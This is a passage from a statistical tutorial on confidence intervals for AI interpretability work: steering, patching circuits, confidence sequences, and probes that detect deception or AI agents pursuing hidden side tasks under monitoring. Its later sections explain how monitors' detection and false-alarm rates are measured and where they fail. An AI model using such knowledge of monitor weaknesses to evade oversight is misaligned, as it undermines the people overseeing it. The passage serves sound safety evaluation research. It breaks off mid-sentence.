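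Adjustment can also make a paired experiment more precise if the researcher has a larger pool of prompts. Suppose the 400 requests are a random sample from a pool of 10,000, and topic explains 30% of the variation in the differences Dᵢ. The sample will contain slightly too many requests on some topics and too few on others. Correcting for this imbalance reduces the standard error from 2.3 to about 1.9 points. With cross-fitting, a poor prediction of Dᵢ reduces precision but does not bias the estimate.

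### Counting independent cases

Researchers often put each question into several templates with different instructions or answer formats. With 100 questions and 5 templates, they get 500 paired differences, but these are not independent. If steering has a large effect on the model's answer to a question in one template, it will probably have a large effect in the others.

Let ρ be the correlation between two differences from the same question, and m the number of templates. The standard error is then larger than the usual calculation suggests by a factor of

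√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is √3. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error rises from 0.045 to 0.077, and the 500 differences contain about as much information as 167 independent ones. An interval based on the smaller standard error would have about 74% coverage instead of 95%.

The researcher can correct this by averaging the five differences for each question and computing the standard error from the 100 averages. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole questions, with all their templates. Several sampled answers to the same prompt should also be averaged together.

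Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, provide some evidence on how much questions affect the direction of activation differences. For each of 20 concepts in three models, they used five pairs of contrasting prompts written by a language model and combined each pair with 100 questions. They scaled the resulting 500 activation differences to length one and divided the variation in their direction into three parts. On average, 42% came from the question, 16% from the prompt pair, and 42% from the combination of the two. The question's share was between 38% and 46% in each model. If questions made no difference, their share would be about 20% by chance.

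These figures describe the vectors that go into a steering direction, not the effect of steering on answers. They support treating the question as the resampling unit when such data train a direction, but they do not give the correlation for an outcome. Still, it is useful to work out what the same split would mean for an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. The estimated variances would be about 0.32 for questions, 0.19 for templates and 0.53 for their combinations. They add up to slightly more than 1 because five templates tend to show less than the full variation among templates. The variance of the average over all 500 cases would then be

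0.32/100 + 0.19/5 + 0.53/500.

| Claim | Terms that count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None that fits the design, since all 500 cases count as independent | – | 0.045 |
| Steering works on new questions in these five templates | Questions and combinations | 0.065 |
| Steering works on new questions in new templates | All three | 0.21 |

Templates have the smallest variance of the three, but they contribute about 90% of the total in the last row because there are only five of them. Adding questions would barely reduce that total. A standard error that depends mainly on five templates is also imprecise, so the multiplier for a 95% interval should be about 2.8 instead of 1.96. A researcher who wants to generalise across templates should write more of them, even if that means using fewer questions.

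When an experiment uses many steering strengths, the number of generated answers can be a particularly misleading guide to sample size. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) needed about 128,000 answers per model to measure how steering towards one behaviour changes others. For each prompt, it fits one slope relating the behaviour's score to the steering strength. The standard error is the standard deviation of these slopes divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so extra strengths make each slope more precise without counting as extra cases. When the study re-estimated all the effects on two separate sets of prompts, the rank correlation between the two sets was between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the model. The estimates therefore agreed well on which effects were larger, but many individual effects could still differ between the sets.

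### When the average hides opposite effects

A correct interval for the average effect does not show how consistently steering works on individual inputs, which can be what a user most needs to know. Braun tested this consistency using the same 36 behaviours and model, Llama 2 7B Chat, as in the tests of how quickly directions stabilise. Each direction came from 250 training pairs, and the test used 500 held-out prompts with two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour.

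The outcome was a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

m = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer.

Steering changes m by Δm. Braun reports the average Δm and the share of inputs for which m moved the wrong way, P(Δm < 0).

Steering worked on average, but about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Braun also trained directions on seven types of prompt, with and without instructions or examples, but between 29% and 43% of inputs overall still moved the wrong way, depending on the type. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, about half of inputs did, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

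A narrow interval for the average effect does not show how often steering backfires on individual prompts. Suppose the effects follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative. The average effect is then 0.43 standard deviations above zero. With 500 prompts, its standard error is 0.045 standard deviations, so the average is almost ten standard errors above zero. A researcher could therefore report overwhelming evidence that steering works on average, even though it backfires on a third of prompts.

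The share of prompts that move the wrong way is also an average, so it needs its own interval. If a third of 500 independent prompts move the wrong way, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 37%. Collecting more prompts narrows this interval but doesn't reduce the share.

The share is harder to measure when answers are sampled. Braun read the logits directly, so a negative Δm is a real response to that direction. In the 400-request example, the model complied with 28 requests only when unsteered, but some of those answers would also have differed between two unsteered runs. A second unsteered run on every request would show how often answers change by chance, much as Yang and colleagues used paraphrases as a baseline for changes in wording.

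Braun found that directions from different prompt types often worked well on different inputs, and for some pairs of types the correlation across inputs was negative. Excluding the inputs that respond badly to one direction may therefore be of little use when steering with another.

The average effect also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probability. If only two answers are possible, an increase in m from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the matching answer from 27% to 73%, while an increase from 4 to 6 raises it from 98.2% to 99.8%. Both are increases of two logits, but users would notice only the first. Raj averages the change in probability, which gives little weight to prompts where the model was already nearly certain. Either scale can be sensible, but the two averages are different estimands and can even differ in sign.

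### Patching effects and unstable circuits

In patching, the corresponding paired difference is the importance of one component for one input. Méloux and colleagues define it for the connections between parts of a network, known as edges. Let x be a prompt, x′ an altered version of it, and Mₑ(x) the value that edge e carries when the model processes x. The score is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)),

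where Y(x, a) is the model's output score for x when the edge carries the value a. Averaging S over prompts gives the edge's population effect. For a single prompt and a given alteration, the model's computation determines the score exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from which prompts and alterations the researcher happens to use.

They computed these exact scores in GPT-2 Small for two tasks. In the first, the model should continue a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. In the second, indirect object identification, it should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the scores across prompts was about half their mean.

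Even with this much variation between prompts, 100 independent prompts would be enough to estimate one edge's average effect with a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and scoring them exactly takes about two runs per edge and prompt, or 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts. Researchers therefore use approximations such as edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient of the output score. The standard deviation of the edge attribution patching scores was often larger than their mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise but doesn't remove the error from the linear approximation.

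Many studies then keep only the most important edges and call them the circuit for the task. A small change in score can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit, so the circuit may differ from one sample of prompts to the next. Similarly, an input with almost no sensitivity can switch between positive and negative when a TCAV score is computed.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each task and repeated the entire search on each dataset. They used GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, and added a third task, matching verbs to singular or plural nouns. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average over models and tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges.

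The index varied widely around this average. GPT-2 Small produced the same circuit every time on the verb task, for an index of 1.00. The instruction-tuned Llama model had an index of only 0.33 on the task with years, which means that two circuits of equal size shared about half their edges. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a standard that only GPT-2 Small on the verb task met.

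Circuits from newly generated datasets and from paraphrased prompts overlapped more than circuits from bootstrap samples, with average indices of 0.79 and 0.80. This is unexpected, because two bootstrap samples should normally differ about as much as two new samples of the same size. The datasets probably differed in other ways too. For Llama 3.2 1B on indirect objects, the circuit's answers disagreed with the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% with new datasets. The bootstrap figure may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change with new data. Even with an index of 0.79, though, two circuits of equal size each have more than a tenth of their edges missing from the other.

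Analytical choices can change the circuit much more than the sample does. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, one set of reasonable choices for the task with years gave a circuit with an index of only 0.09 relative to the most typical circuit. The two analyses differed in how they combined the scores (sum or median) and in what they substituted for an edge's value (the value from an altered prompt or an average). Those choices define different effects, so an interval around one effect should not be expected to include the other.

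Reporting how often each edge appears across circuits is more informative than reporting a single circuit. When Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for GPT-2 Small, only 464 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. A researcher could make a fairly strong claim about those seven edges and treat the rest as uncertain.

### Declaring what the interval is about

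An unstable search does not prevent a precise statement about one particular circuit. A researcher can freeze the circuit, choose new prompts and estimate how well it works. Asiaee calls the method for such estimates Certified Interventional Fidelity. It requires a declared distribution 𝒟 of inputs, a declared distribution Π of interventions, and a score R between 0 and 1. The estimand is

θ = E[R(X, I)], with X drawn from 𝒟 and I from Π.

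In patching experiments, the score is usually the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores. Let g_clean be the output score on the original prompt, g_corr the score on an altered prompt, and g_patch the score on the altered prompt after the researcher copies in the circuit's activations from the original run. The recovery is

R = (g_patch − g_corr)/(g_clean − g_corr),

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. These limits make the guarantees simple, but they can hide failures. Suppose a patch restores the behaviour fully on nine prompts out of ten and, on the tenth, moves the output the wrong way by half the gap. The average recovery is 0.85 without the limits and 0.90 with them. The share of negative values is worth reporting separately here too.

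The choice of Π can decide the result. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping the units whose activations varied most. Asiaee then replaced a random selection of the remaining activations with those from another image, made the same replacements in the full network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each activation had a 10% chance of replacement, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Readers couldn't interpret a reported "99% fidelity" without knowing the replacement rate.

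### Confidence sequences

Researchers usually look at the results before an experiment is over. They may stop after 200 prompts if the effect is clear, or add more if it is borderline. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this. With five equally spaced looks at the data, the chance that the interval excludes the true value at least once rises from 5% to about 14%, and with unlimited looks the interval will eventually exclude it.

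A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability 95%, all contain the estimand. The researcher can therefore check the results after every run and stop for any reason. Asiaee constructs confidence sequences in two ways.

The simpler construction starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For a number of runs n fixed in advance and a permitted error rate δ, it gives an interval that extends

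√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

to each side of the average. It needs no normal approximation, only independent scores between 0 and 1. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee divides the error rate among them, with 6δ/(π²n²) for the look after run n. These amounts add up to δ over an unlimited number of looks. The resulting intervals are wide, because they make no use of how little the scores may vary. After 2,000 runs they still extend 0.07 to each side.

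The other construction imagines a gambler who bets against each candidate value c for the mean. The gambler starts with a capital of 1, and after each score R the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(R − c),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the score. If c is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The confidence sequence therefore drops every candidate against which the gambler has made that much money. Scores that vary little allow the capital to grow quickly, so they lead to narrower intervals.

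The 400-request example shows how this works. The differences of −1, 0 and 1 become scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and an effect of zero becomes a mean of 0.5. Suppose the gambler always stakes λ = 0.5 on a positive effect. Each request with compliance only under steering multiplies the capital by 1.25, and each with compliance only without steering multiplies it by 0.75. After 60 of the former and 28 of the latter, the capital is

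1.25⁶⁰ × 0.75²⁸ ≈ 207.

This is well above 20, so the researcher can rule out zero even after checking the results continuously. For a two-sided interval, the gambler can put half the capital on a positive deviation from each candidate and half on a negative one. That gives an interval from about 1.7 to 14.5 points, compared with 3.5 to 12.5 for the ordinary interval. It is wider because it remains valid even if the researcher can stop at any time. A Hoeffding sequence would extend about 28 points to each side, which is too wide to be useful here.

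Asiaee used betting strategies that adjust their stakes as the scores come in, and applied both constructions to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The aim was to certify that average recovery is at least 0.90, so the experiment stops when the lower end of the interval reaches that value.

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.95, betting |
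|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attention heads | 0.964 | 110 | More than 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 attention heads | 0.959 | 118 | More than 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 13 attention heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text. For the 13-head circuit, a gambler who always made Asiaee's maximum stake of 0.5 against a candidate value of 0.90 would gain about 3.6% per run and reach a wealth of 20 after about 85 runs. It actually takes 102 runs because the gambler starts with no stake and has to learn to bet on high scores.

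The reduction from 1,875 runs to 102 is large partly because the Hoeffding sequence is so conservative. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an ordinary interval after 102 runs would extend only about 0.02 to each side and would also support the claim, as long as the researcher had fixed the number of runs in advance. Betting allows the researcher to stop early, with a modest loss of precision.

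The results also fit the instability Méloux and colleagues found. All the circuits in the table passed the 0.90 test, including one with only three heads, so high recovery cannot show that a circuit is the only one or that every head in it is necessary. To show that one circuit is better than another, a researcher should test both on the same prompts and interventions and compute a confidence sequence for the paired difference. In the digit experiment, two versions of the network, shrunk by different methods, differed by 3.3 percentage points in how often they disagreed with the original. The Hoeffding interval for this difference extended 6.7 points to each side and included zero, while the betting interval extended 1.6 points and excluded it.

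Asiaee checked coverage with 500 repeated experiments on one reduced version of the digit network. In the hardest test, the researcher checks the interval after every ten runs and stops as soon as it excludes a value chosen in advance. The betting sequences had coverage of at least 93.0% for 90% intervals, 96.6% for 95% intervals, and 99.2% for 99% intervals. The Hoeffding sequences had 100% coverage in every test, which confirms that they are wider than necessary.

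Neither construction corrects for related prompts. If each question appears in five templates, the researcher should use one average score per question, which still lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee applies to a circuit or direction chosen beforehand, not to the best of many tried on the same prompts.

### Sampling more where failures occur

After seeing a few failures, a researcher may want to test more interventions like the ones that caused them. A plain average would then exaggerate how common failures are. Asiaee corrects for this with weights. Before each run, the researcher draws the intervention from a mixture,

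q = (1 − a)Π + a·q̃,

where q̃ can favour suspected failures in any way and a is the share of runs that use it. Each score then gets the weight Π(I)/q(I), how likely the intervention is under the declared distribution relative to the mixture. Because every intervention keeps at least 1 − a of its original probability, no weight exceeds 1/(1 − a).

Suppose recovery is 0.5 for a tenth of the interventions and 1 for the rest, so the true average is 0.95. A researcher devotes 30% of the runs to the difficult tenth and draws the rest at random from all interventions. Difficult interventions then make up 37% of all runs, and the plain average falls to about 0.82. Weighting the difficult interventions by 0.27 and the others by 1.43 brings the expected average back to 0.95.

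The weights keep the estimate correct but don't necessarily reduce the number of runs needed. In the digit experiments, Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with an adaptive version that learned from past failures, using five random seeds for each. To show that a poor network had a fidelity below 0.70, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 runs and adaptive sampling needed 118. To show that a good network had a fidelity of at least 0.90, the medians were 1,217 runs for ordinary sampling and 3,800 for adaptive sampling. Five seeds are too few for a precise comparison, but these results give no reason to expect adaptive sampling to certify fidelity faster. It is more useful for collecting examples of failure to study.

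The guarantee assumes that the prompts still come from the declared distribution 𝒟. A researcher who also selects difficult prompts, such as long conversations in which a politeness direction seems to backfire, has to include each prompt's selection probability in the weights.

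## Uncertainty in safety claims based on probes

A probe only reads an activation, whereas steering and patching change it and measure the result. A developer who says "our probe catches deception" could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own confidence interval.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | What the interval requires |
|---|---|---|
| The probe detects deception in data of this kind | Detection rate and false-alarm rate | Labelled cases that played no part in training or tuning the probe |
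| The model deceives in a stated share of conversations | The average of the true labels | Probe scores for all conversations and human labels for a sample with known selection probabilities |
| The model uses the information that the probe reads | The effect of changing that information | A steering or patching experiment |

### Ranking cases and raising alarms

Most probe studies summarise accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means a perfect ranking.

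For each deceptive case, let V be the share of honest cases that score lower. For each honest case, let W be the share of deceptive cases that score higher. With n₁ deceptive and n₀ honest cases, all independent, the standard error is approximately

√(Var(V)/n₁ + Var(W)/n₀).

The smaller group usually determines the precision. If V and W both have a standard deviation of 0.1, 50 deceptive and 5,000 honest cases give a standard error of 0.014. Doubling the honest cases barely changes it, while doubling the deceptive ones reduces it to 0.010.

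When the ranking is perfect, every V and W is 1, so the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. A bootstrap has the same problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports many AUROCs of 1.000 and points out that they do not imply zero uncertainty about new examples. If a threshold fixed in advance made no errors on 150 cases, the 95% interval for its error rate would still extend to 2.4%.

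The AUROC also averages over all thresholds, but a monitor uses only one. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on AI agents that carried out an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. On a set of tasks called BashArena, their best probe for one agent had an AUROC of 0.980, and a language model that read the transcript had 0.976. At thresholds where each flagged 1% of the harmless steps, the probe detected 73% of the side-task steps and the language model only 35%. The language model or its provider refused to score 0.6% of the steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted refusals as maximum suspicion, so refusals on harmless steps may have accounted for part of the 1% that the language model flagged.

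False-alarm rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the ROC curve's width. A detector that catches nothing in that range can still have an AUROC of almost 0.99. For a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms, the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate is therefore more useful than AUROC, and it needs its own confidence interval.

### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose a researcher fixes a probe's threshold, tests it on 300 honest conversations and gets 3 false alarms. The estimated false-alarm rate is 1%. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, which includes impossible negative rates. An exact interval uses the binomial distribution instead. Its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more false alarms would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would have that probability. This interval runs from about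 0.2% to 2.9%.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is deceptive and the probe detects 95% of the deceptive ones. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (lower end) | About 200 | 31% |
| 1% (estimate) | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 2.9% (upper end) | About 2,900 | 3% |

With 30 false alarms in 3,000 honest conversations, the estimated false-alarm rate would be the same, but its interval would shrink to 0.7%–1.4%, and the share of alarms that are true would lie between 6% and 12%. These figures still assume a known prevalence. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations were deceptive, fewer than 1% of alarms would be true at the estimated false-alarm rate.

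Test sets usually contain far more deception than real use does. In the BashArena comparison, almost half of the steps were positive, so about 98% of the probe's alarms were correct. If only 1 in 1,000 steps were positive, about 7% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, such as a step or a whole run. That agent's honest BashArena runs averaged 78 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 54% of honest runs would contain at least one. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that share, but an operator who reviews whole runs still needs an estimate of the rate per run.

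### Error from choosing the threshold

Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure detection. They chose the lowest score that at most 1% of the negative steps reach, so the 1% in their results is a setting, not a measured false-alarm rate.

If a researcher set the threshold at the third-highest score among 300 honest conversations, exactly 3 of them would be false alarms, however good or bad the probe was. Across repeated studies, the threshold's true false-alarm rate on new conversations would average about 1%, but in 95% of studies it would fall between 0.2% and 2.4%.

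The detection rate varies with the threshold too. Let p be the detection rate at a false-alarm rate f, and let s be the slope of the curve there, meaning the number of points of detection gained for each additional point of false alarms. The approximate variance of the estimated detection rate is

p(1 − p)/n₁ + s² · f(1 − f)/n₀.

For one agent, Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probe detected 46% of positive steps at a 1% false-alarm rate and 64% at 2%, so s, the rise in detection per point of false-alarm rate, is about 18. With 300 independent positive steps and 300 independent negative steps, the first term, from sampling the positive steps, gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Including the second term, from setting the threshold on the negative steps, raises it to about 11 points. An interval that ignored the choice of threshold would therefore be far too narrow for the detection rate at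 a 1% false-alarm rate. The actual test had 25,120 negative steps, which makes the second term much smaller, though not as small as it would be with 25,120 independent steps, because steps from the same run are related.

If the claim is about a probe's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, the researcher should recompute the threshold in every bootstrap resample. If it is about a monitor with a fixed threshold, the researcher should set that threshold on one group of conversations and measure the detection and false-alarm rates on another. Choosing the threshold that maximizes accuracy on the test data is worse than either method because it biases the measured accuracy upwards.

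### What the published intervals resample

Hollinsworth and colleagues resample whole runs 1,000 times for the agent tests. This matters because one agent's results on SHADE-Arena, their other set of agent tasks, include 21,703 steps from 699 runs. If two steps from the same run had a correlation of just 0.1, treating steps as independent would make the standard error half as large as it should be.

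Resampling runs may still not be enough. BashArena has one honest run and four side-task runs for each main task, and these five runs are related, so resampling main tasks would be safer. Every resample of the SHADE-Arena results keeps the same 14 scenarios, so the interval describes new runs of those scenarios. For a claim about new scenarios, the effective sample size is closer to 14 than to 699.

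The same study uses other resampling units elsewhere. For multiple-choice questions in which a hint pressured the model to change its answer, it resamples questions. For politically sensitive topics, it resamples individual answers, although it has many answers to each of 90 questions. The intervals for these topics are probably too narrow for a claim about new questions.

The main intervals hold the trained probe fixed, so they leave out retraining variance. In an analysis of training-set size, Hollinsworth and colleagues resample both the runs and the probes trained on different draws of the data. Increasing the training set from 39,000 to about 153,000 rows raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations of agent and probe type, and the intervals for nine of these gains exclude zero. But two of the three agents had only one trained probe of each type at each of these sizes. The largest gain, 0.175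 with an interval of 0.154 to 0.198, comes from one of these two agents, so its interval reflects variation between runs but not the possibility that the smaller training set happened to give an unusually poor probe.

All of these intervals also hold the labels fixed. In the agent tests, a model judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, read each step without its context and decided whether it served the side task. Once the judge marked a step, every later step in that run counted as positive. When the same judge also saw the agent's reasoning, it agreed with its original labels on an estimated 97.3% of SHADE-Arena steps. Some of the changed labels would not affect a step's class, but even rare label errors matter at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 0.5% of the steps counted as harmless served a side task and the probe flagged 73% of those, more than a third of its apparent false alarms would be correct detections.

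### Estimating how often deception occurs

The share of conversations a probe flags is a poor estimate of how often a model deceives. Suppose 2% of conversations are deceptive, and the probe flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It then flags 1.9% of all conversations correctly and 0.98% wrongly, for a total of about 2.9% instead of the true 2%.

Human labels for a random sample can correct this. Let f(X) be the probe's score for a conversation X, let Y be 1 if a person judges the conversation deceptive and 0 otherwise, and let n of the N conversations have labels. The corrected estimate is

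θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ)),

where the first sum runs over all conversations and the second over the labelled ones. On average the second term equals the true rate minus the average score, so the estimate is unbiased for any probe that was fixed beforehand. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, note that survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. Their results give the variance

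Var(Y)/N + (1/n − 1/N) · Var(Y − f(X)).

A better probe makes the second term smaller, which narrows the interval. The estimand is the rate of deception as the labellers define it, regardless of how good the probe is.

To see the connection with double machine learning, let R be 1 if a conversation has a human label and let π be the known probability that it gets one. The score for one conversation is

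ψ = f(X) + (R/π)(Y − f(X)) − θ.

This is one half of the doubly robust score, with labelled conversations in the place of polite requests. If f is off by ta(X), the average of ψ changes by

t · E[a(X)(1 − R/π)].

R has mean π whatever the conversation, so the change is zero. The score is therefore orthogonal to errors in the probe, and because π is known, this holds for errors of any size. If the researcher had to estimate π, the remaining bias would depend on the product of the errors in π and f, as in ordinary double machine learning.

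A noisy probe can make the estimate worse than one based on the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the scores by a factor λ, which Lee and Kim derive as the slope in a regression of the labels on the scores. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the same probe, with 1,000 of 50,000 conversations chosen at random and labeled.

| True rate of deception | Labels only | Corrected flags, λ = 1 | Corrected flags, best λ |
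|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

In the second row, false alarms are ten times as common as deception, so the plain correction adds a lot of noise. The best λ is about 0.09, close to the share of alarms that are true. With this λ, the probe improves the estimate only slightly.

When deception is rare, it may seem better to label every conversation the probe flags. The probe would flag about 550 of the 50,000 conversations, which leaves 450 labels for a random sample of the rest. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction stays unbiased with unequal sampling if the researcher knows the sampling probabilities and weights each labelled case by the inverse of its probability. In this example, each flagged conversation has a weight of 1 and each labelled conversation from the rest has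 a weight of about 110.

The 450 labeled conversations would probably contain no deception, since the probe misses only 2 or 3 cases in the whole log. The estimated rate would then be very close to 0.1%, with an apparent standard error of zero. But finding no deception in 450 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to 0.8% among the conversations without an alarm. The researcher therefore couldn't rule out an overall rate of 0.9%, nine times the true rate. To lower the limit on missed deception to 0.1%, people would have to label about 3,700 conversations without an alarm and find no deception.

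For rates that are low but not this extreme, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) computes intervals on the logit scale, which keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. Researchers who label conversations until the interval is narrow enough need a confidence sequence. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) constructs one from model and human labels. In a test on news headlines, this method needed 616 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, compared with 742 for the best existing method. However, 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the test provides little evidence about how the method performs on rare events.

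A researcher can estimate a difference in rates in the same way, for example between conversations with and without steering. Chernozhukov and colleagues tested this on a randomised trial that paid some participants $1,000 a month and others $50. A language model predicted each person's outcomes under both payments, and the analysis used the real outcomes of 10% of each group. Adding the predictions reduced the variance by 15% to 46% across 14 outcomes, compared with using those real outcomes alone. The 95% intervals contained the difference in the full data 94.7% of the time, on average.

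### When the labels also train the probe

The correction fails if it uses the same labels that trained the probe. Suppose a flexible probe reproduces all 1,000 of its training labels but has the usual error rates on other conversations. Every labelled difference Y − f(X) is then zero, so the correction is also zero and the estimate returns to about 2.9%. The apparent standard error is less than 0.1 percentage points, so the interval almost never contains the true value of 2%.

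Cross-fitting the probe keeps the estimate unbiased. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) corrects each model using only labels left out of its training, and assigns each unlabeled conversation the average score from all the models.

The probes from different folds also have to be similar. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) requires the difference between each probe and their average to vanish as the number of labels grows. Chernozhukov and colleagues similarly require the fitted models to converge, but they can do so at any speed and to a wrong limit. This is much easier to satisfy than the n^(−1/4) condition for double machine learning, because the researcher knows the weights and only has to learn the predictions. With a few dozen deceptive examples, though, probes from different folds may still differ a lot, and the normal approximation may be poor.

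### Model judges and unrepresentative labels

Many studies use a model to label deception, so the model's error rates affect every number that depends on its labels. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-Nano to decide whether responses were deceptive. The model's F1 score against human labels was 0.916. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of responses labeled deceptive that are deceptive) and recall (the share of deceptive responses that the model finds).

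A judge's F1 score doesn't determine how far its measured rate is from the true one. Precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.955 give the same F1 as the reverse. According to the judge, one model deceived in 47% of a benchmark's 300 scenarios. The true rate would be 43% with the first pair of values and 51% with the second. Sampling error alone gives an interval of about 41% to 53%, so the judge's errors could matter about as much as sampling error.

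One way to correct a judge, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adopts, is to estimate its sensitivity and specificity on labelled examples and compute

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example with 50,000 conversations, a judged rate of 2.9%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% give the true rate of 2%. If the specificity were really 98.5%, the true rate would be about 1.5%, so a half-point error in specificity changes the result by about half a point. This method also assumes that both error rates are the same in the labelled examples and in the conversations of interest, which may not be true because a judge that detects crude lies can miss subtle ones. Correcting with a random sample of the same conversations avoids that assumption.

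Often the labelled conversations are not a random sample. Raters may skip disturbing content, or the labels may come from an earlier test with different users. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this with the estimator

θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σ μ̂(Wᵢ, Ŷᵢ) + (1/N_s) Σ α̂ⱼ (Yⱼ − μ̂(Wⱼ, Ŷⱼ)).

The first sum covers the N_t cases from the target population, and the second covers the N_s cases from the source population that supplied the human ratings. W describes the rater and the content, and Ŷ is the rating from a model judge that plays the role of a particular kind of person. The function μ̂ predicts the human rating from W and Ŷ. The weight α̂ is larger for kinds of cases that are under-represented among the completed ratings, and zero where a rating is missing.

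As with other doubly robust estimates, only the product of the errors in μ̂ and α̂ has to be small, so the judge can be inaccurate. Every kind of target case must also have some chance of a human rating, which rules out labelling only the alarms. Finally, cases with the same W must receive the same ratings on average in both populations. Guerdan and colleagues describe the content in W by a 15-dimensional embedding, so information that the embedding omits can break this last condition.

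The experiments tested the method on three datasets: one fully synthetic, one with real conversations from the PRISM collection and GPT-5 ratings in place of human ones, and one with real conversations and human ratings from the DICES collection. They varied the difference between the populations, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the judge, with 40 trials per setting. The table gives the average coverage of the 95% intervals.

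| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the available human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI, a recalibrated version of PPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights from the Riesz loss | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ did badly because the experiment violates its assumption of random labelling, not because its formula is wrong. The last two rows differ only in how the researchers learned the weights, so the difference in their results shows how hard the weights are to estimate from text. Even the best version fell short of 95% on the only dataset with human ratings. When researchers can choose which conversations people label, selecting them randomly with known probabilities is much safer than learning the weights afterwards.

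### What a high score measures

A probe can have a high, precisely estimated AUROC and still measure something other than deception. This can happen when an evaluation pools data from different conditions. Suppose a model deceives in 95% of responses when the prompt requests a falsehood and in 5% otherwise. A detector that identifies only which prompt the model received has an AUROC of 0.95 on the pooled data but 0.5 within each condition.

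Asad and colleagues built a detector from a model's own rating of how likely its answer was to be correct. Its AUROC reached 0.99 when they pooled conditions with and without requests for falsehoods, but they caution that this may partly reflect differences between the prompts. Within conditions without such requests, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.88 for their two main models. Anyone who claims that a detector recognises deception rather than instructions to deceive should report the AUROC within conditions.

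Jayabahu studied a purer case of the same problem. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the task is to tell the truth to an "ally" and the opposite to a "rival". On ally trials, the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are always equal. A probe trained on those trials to read the truth is therefore the very same probe as one trained to read the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so

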